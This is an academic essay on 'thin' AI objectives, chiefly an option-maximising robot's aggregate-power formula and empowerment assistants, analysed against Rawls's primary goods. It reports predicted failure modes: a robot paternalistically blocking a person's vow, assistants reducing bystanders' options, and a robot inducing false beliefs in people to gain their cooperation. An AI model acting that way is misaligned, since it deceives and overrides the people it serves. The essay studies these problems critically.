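Suppose the designer adds "living under the vow" to the goals and sets ξ, η and ρ to 1. The loss at each step is then 1 divided by the number of goals the woman can attain, and the robot tries to keep the discounted total low. If the robot blocks the vow, she can always attain eight goals, so the loss is 1/8 at every step. If it leaves the vow open, she can attain nine, and the loss is 1/9 until she takes the vow. Afterwards she can attain only two, being in the convent and living under the vow, and the loss is 1/2 at every step.

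A robot that ignores the future leaves the vow open to her, because 1/9 is less than 1/8. If γ_r is 0.99, as in the 2025 simulation, the robot leaves it open only if it expects her to take the vow less often than about once in 2,700 steps. This calculation isn't in their paper, but it resembles their result for the destroy button.

The robot would treat some promises differently. If a man who drinks too much asks it to lock the cupboard, helping him may preserve his health and so his later options. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to weigh the use of a dangerous object against the power a person might lose by harming himself. It would therefore tend to help people who bind themselves to keep more options later, and resist people who bind themselves because they think one way of life is worth giving up the others for. Many people, including the nun, would reject that distinction.

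A boundary constraint could forbid the robot from obstructing her decisions about her own life. The robot would then have to let her go to the convent, though it might not help her get there.

### Equal weights are still weights

Heitzig and Potham's "Neutrality" axiom requires a person's power to depend only on how many goals she can attain and how reliably, not on which goals they are. That makes the name reasonable, but the axiom doesn't make the objective neutral between ways of life, because it gives visiting a dying sister the same weight as reaching a vending machine.

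Suppose a care-home resident can attain four goals, and the robot has time for one job. Clearing the corridor would let her reach four more rooms, bringing her total to eight goals, or 3 bits. Repairing her telephone would let her call two relatives, bringing her total to six goals, or about 2.6 bits. If all goals count equally, the robot clears the corridor. If each call counted three times as much as a room, repairing the telephone would bring her total to the equivalent of ten goals, or about 3.3 bits, and the robot would do that instead.

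This is Rawls's index problem with goals in place of goods, and designers face Arneson's choice between common weights and personal ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground in which the robot starts out ignorant of people's goals and gradually forms beliefs about them. It would then replace the equal sum with an average weighted by how likely each goal is. The faster it learned, the more it would behave like an assistant that pursues what it thinks the person wants, rather than like their original robot.

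That would help the resident if she kept reaching for the telephone. But if it has been broken for a year, she may have stopped trying, and a robot that learns from her behaviour will conclude that she doesn't much want to call anyone. Sen's public discussion had the same difficulty. Heitzig and Potham mention a rate of unlearning as well as a rate of learning, which might let the robot keep giving some weight to goals she no longer shows. Whoever sets that rate decides how far to trust people's present habits as a guide to what is good for them.

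There is little published evidence on weights. The 2025 simulation counted every open square equally, which is reasonable because the squares have no meaning to anyone. The index problem concerns goals that count for more than others, and researchers have yet to report how such differences change the results.

### Goods that people can only have together

Another axiom, "Individualism", makes the aggregate depend only on each person's own power. Nagel's objection therefore suggests that this robot will overlook shared ways of life, but that prediction is only partly right.

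Suppose each of a town's 20 shopkeepers might want a quiet day of rest, which nobody can bring about alone because every shop must close. When the robot estimates one shopkeeper's chances, it averages over everyone else's possible goals. If each of the other 19 closes with probability 1/2, her chance of a quiet town is about 1 in 524,000, so this goal adds almost nothing to her score. She can attain two goals, opening her shop and closing it, which gives her a power of 1 bit.

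Now suppose a law closes every shop. She can no longer open hers, but her shop is closed and the town is quiet, which still makes two goals and a score of 1 bit. The law doesn't change anyone's score, so an individualist robot has no reason to oppose it.

This is better than Rawls's critics might have expected, because a goal in this framework can be any state of the world, including how other people live, whereas primary goods are things that individuals hold. Schwartz's socialist could list "nobody works for wages" as a goal. The bias can still return through how the designer describes the goals. If the designer divides opening the shop into serving breakfast, lunch and dinner, the law again takes options away from everyone. If the designer leaves out the quiet town, the robot can't count the loss of it.

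Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could instead measure the power of groups to achieve collective goals. But 20 shopkeepers can form more than a million groups, and someone would have to decide how much each group matters.

Unlike Rawls, the robot can't dismiss a man who enjoys seeing others less free than himself, because any state can count as a goal. "My neighbours can't leave their houses" is one such goal, and his ability to attain it raises his score. The robot would usually still refuse to help him, since his neighbours' losses count too and the aggregate favours people with little power. Heitzig and Potham expect it to be especially reluctant to give people the means to harm others. But it would refuse because the losses outweigh the gain, which is the utilitarian reasoning that Rawls rejected. Designers who agree with Rawls need a boundary constraint or a list that leaves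 out unjust goals, and either requires some principle of right.

### Whose options count

The prediction about people the objective leaves out has the best experimental support. Assistants that empowered only their user often reduced a bystander's options. When Yang and colleagues counted the bystander's options too, they weighted the two people equally and acknowledged that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". They also doubt that the remedy will work well with many bystanders, because the assistant would need to know what each one can do.

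Rawls has to make a similar choice when he decides whom the parties represent. He chooses citizens with the two moral powers, and his description doesn't mention being human. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could in principle qualify even without feelings. They don't think any current system has the two powers, or that future systems will acquire them unless developers deliberately design for them.

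The first power, a sense of justice, requires acting from fair principles and not merely in line with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take this to mean reliably following the principles even when breaking them would be advantageous, which requires no particular feeling. The second power is the capacity for a conception of the good, which they argue need not refer to feelings either. An artist may care about her work and not at all about her own happiness, and Rawls would still say that she has a conception of the good.

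Primary goods could then benefit the system the way they benefit anyone else, as means to its ends. A system that cared about scientific research could spend income on computing power, and could use free choice of occupation, protection from interference, and perhaps public office. A critic will object that nothing can be good for a machine without feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this objection relies on a disputed theory of welfare, which a political conception of the person must not assume.

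This is a persuasive reading of the later Rawls, because he never measured the value of income by how it feels to have it. It is less clear that the ends would be the system's own, since developers train it to have them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that upbringing shapes human ends too, and that what matters is being able to revise them. That is fair, but parents don't normally choose a child's ends in order to sell her services, and they don't normally keep the power to retrain her.

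Most thin objectives avoid the issue by counting only humans. Heitzig and Potham expect the question of who counts as human to become difficult in very large settings. Their robot's objective doesn't count the robot's own options, so if the robot ever became a person in Rawls's sense, its designers would have built a citizen whose objective leaves out its own interests.

Adding artificial persons to the sum wouldn't be a simple solution either. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject the idea that existing principles can apply to them unchanged, partly because such a system could copy itself and merge the copies again, which makes it unclear how many votes it should have. Copying also causes trouble in the formula for aggregate power. With ξ = 1, a human and an artificial person with eight goals each both add 1/8 to the sum that the robot tries to keep small. If the artificial person splits into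 eight copies that share its resources, and each can attain only one goal, the copies together add 8. Giving each copy a second goal would reduce the sum by 4, while doubling the human's goals would reduce it by only 1/16, so the rule that protects the least powerful humans would make the robot work almost entirely for the copies.

### From "not neutral" to "needs a complete theory"

Thin objectives therefore contain judgments about value, in their lists of goals, their weights and their choice of whom to count. But this doesn't mean designers must work out a complete theory of the good. Rawls's list of primary goods was open to dispute, but it settled far less than a ranking of lives would. Someone who accepts the list has taken a position on income and free speech, but doesn't have to say whether a violinist lives better than a man who counts grass.

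The city and the village can be compared without a complete theory too. Let w be the weight on places and 1 − w the weight on ties. The two lives then score:

city = 3w

village = w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2w

The city scores higher only if w is above 0.6, so people who think ties matter at least as much as places can disagree about the exact weight and still all rank the village first. They have made one judgment about value without deciding what friendship is for or whether villagers are better people.

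A designer could use Sen's approach to decide when a robot may act on its own. If clearing a corridor gives a resident more rooms and more neighbours to visit, it is an improvement under any positive weights, so the robot may do it without asking. If moving her to the city helps her under some reasonable weights and harms her under others, the robot should ask her. The approach would fail if reasonable weights rarely gave the same answer. Researchers could test this by counting how many of a care robot's ordinary decisions change with the choice of reasonable weights.

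Such a robot still needs some value content, because somebody has to decide that ties belong in the comparison. It also can't always wait for agreement, because doing nothing is a choice too when a resident has collapsed or two people need help at once. So a partial account needs rules for emergencies and conflicts, but these don't amount to a ranking of lives.

Adding detail about what one person wants doesn't always improve an AI's objective. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the assistant with a fuller account of its user's good, but no account of anyone else's, harmed bystanders more often, and still more detail about the user would not have helped them.

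Another reason to keep an objective thin, independent of neutrality, is to limit how far a robot inspects people's inner lives. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls preferred primary goods to utility partly because he didn't want citizens' claims to depend on such inspection. A robot that serves people without forming beliefs about their actual goals partly avoids it, but may still learn a great deal about their minds in other ways. Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a model of how reliably people choose, which they suggest estimating from observations, citing a study that classifies mental workload from recordings of brain activity.

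### Where the comparison breaks down

An omission is more dangerous in an AI objective than in Rawls's list of primary goods. Rawls's citizens decide for themselves how to use their primary goods. Someone whom the list suits badly may receive income she has little use for, but she can leave it unspent. An AI system acts directly to increase whatever its objective measures. If the measure leaves out friendship, the system may repeatedly damage friendships to increase something the measure includes.

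Rawls also expected citizens to be able to examine the principles they live under. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe his publicity condition as requiring that citizens accept the principles and know that others do, agree on the general beliefs behind them, and can study the full justification. Citizens can then argue about the principles and vote to change the institutions. A care home resident is unlikely to know her robot's value of ξ, and she has no vote on it. Heitzig and Potham predict that their robot might sometimes get people to cooperate by giving them false beliefs about each other. This would violate the publicity condition outright, because the method works only while people don't know about it.

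A published formula is easier to criticize than a preference model that nobody can read, because anyone can look at the "Individualism" axiom and object to it. The parts that the system learns, such as its division of the world into states and its model of how people behave, are harder to examine.

Rawls's principles apply to a society's basic institutions. They affect what a woman can earn and whether she may worship, but not who visits her. A household robot might influence her visits, meals and telephone calls, so a small bias towards places over ties could affect far more of her life than the same bias in a tax code.

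But a system that close to people can correct mistakes that a government can't. Pogge defended resources as a public standard partly because officials can't observe what people are able to do. A robot that goes with Ruth to the bus stop can see that there is no ramp. It also doesn't need one set of weights for everyone, because it doesn't have to settle citizens' competing claims every time it helps someone. If Ana cares more about income and Ben about authority, Rawls needs an index that both can accept, while an assistant can help Ana find better-paid work and Ben find a job with more say. If the assistant has time to help only one of them, it needs such an index too.
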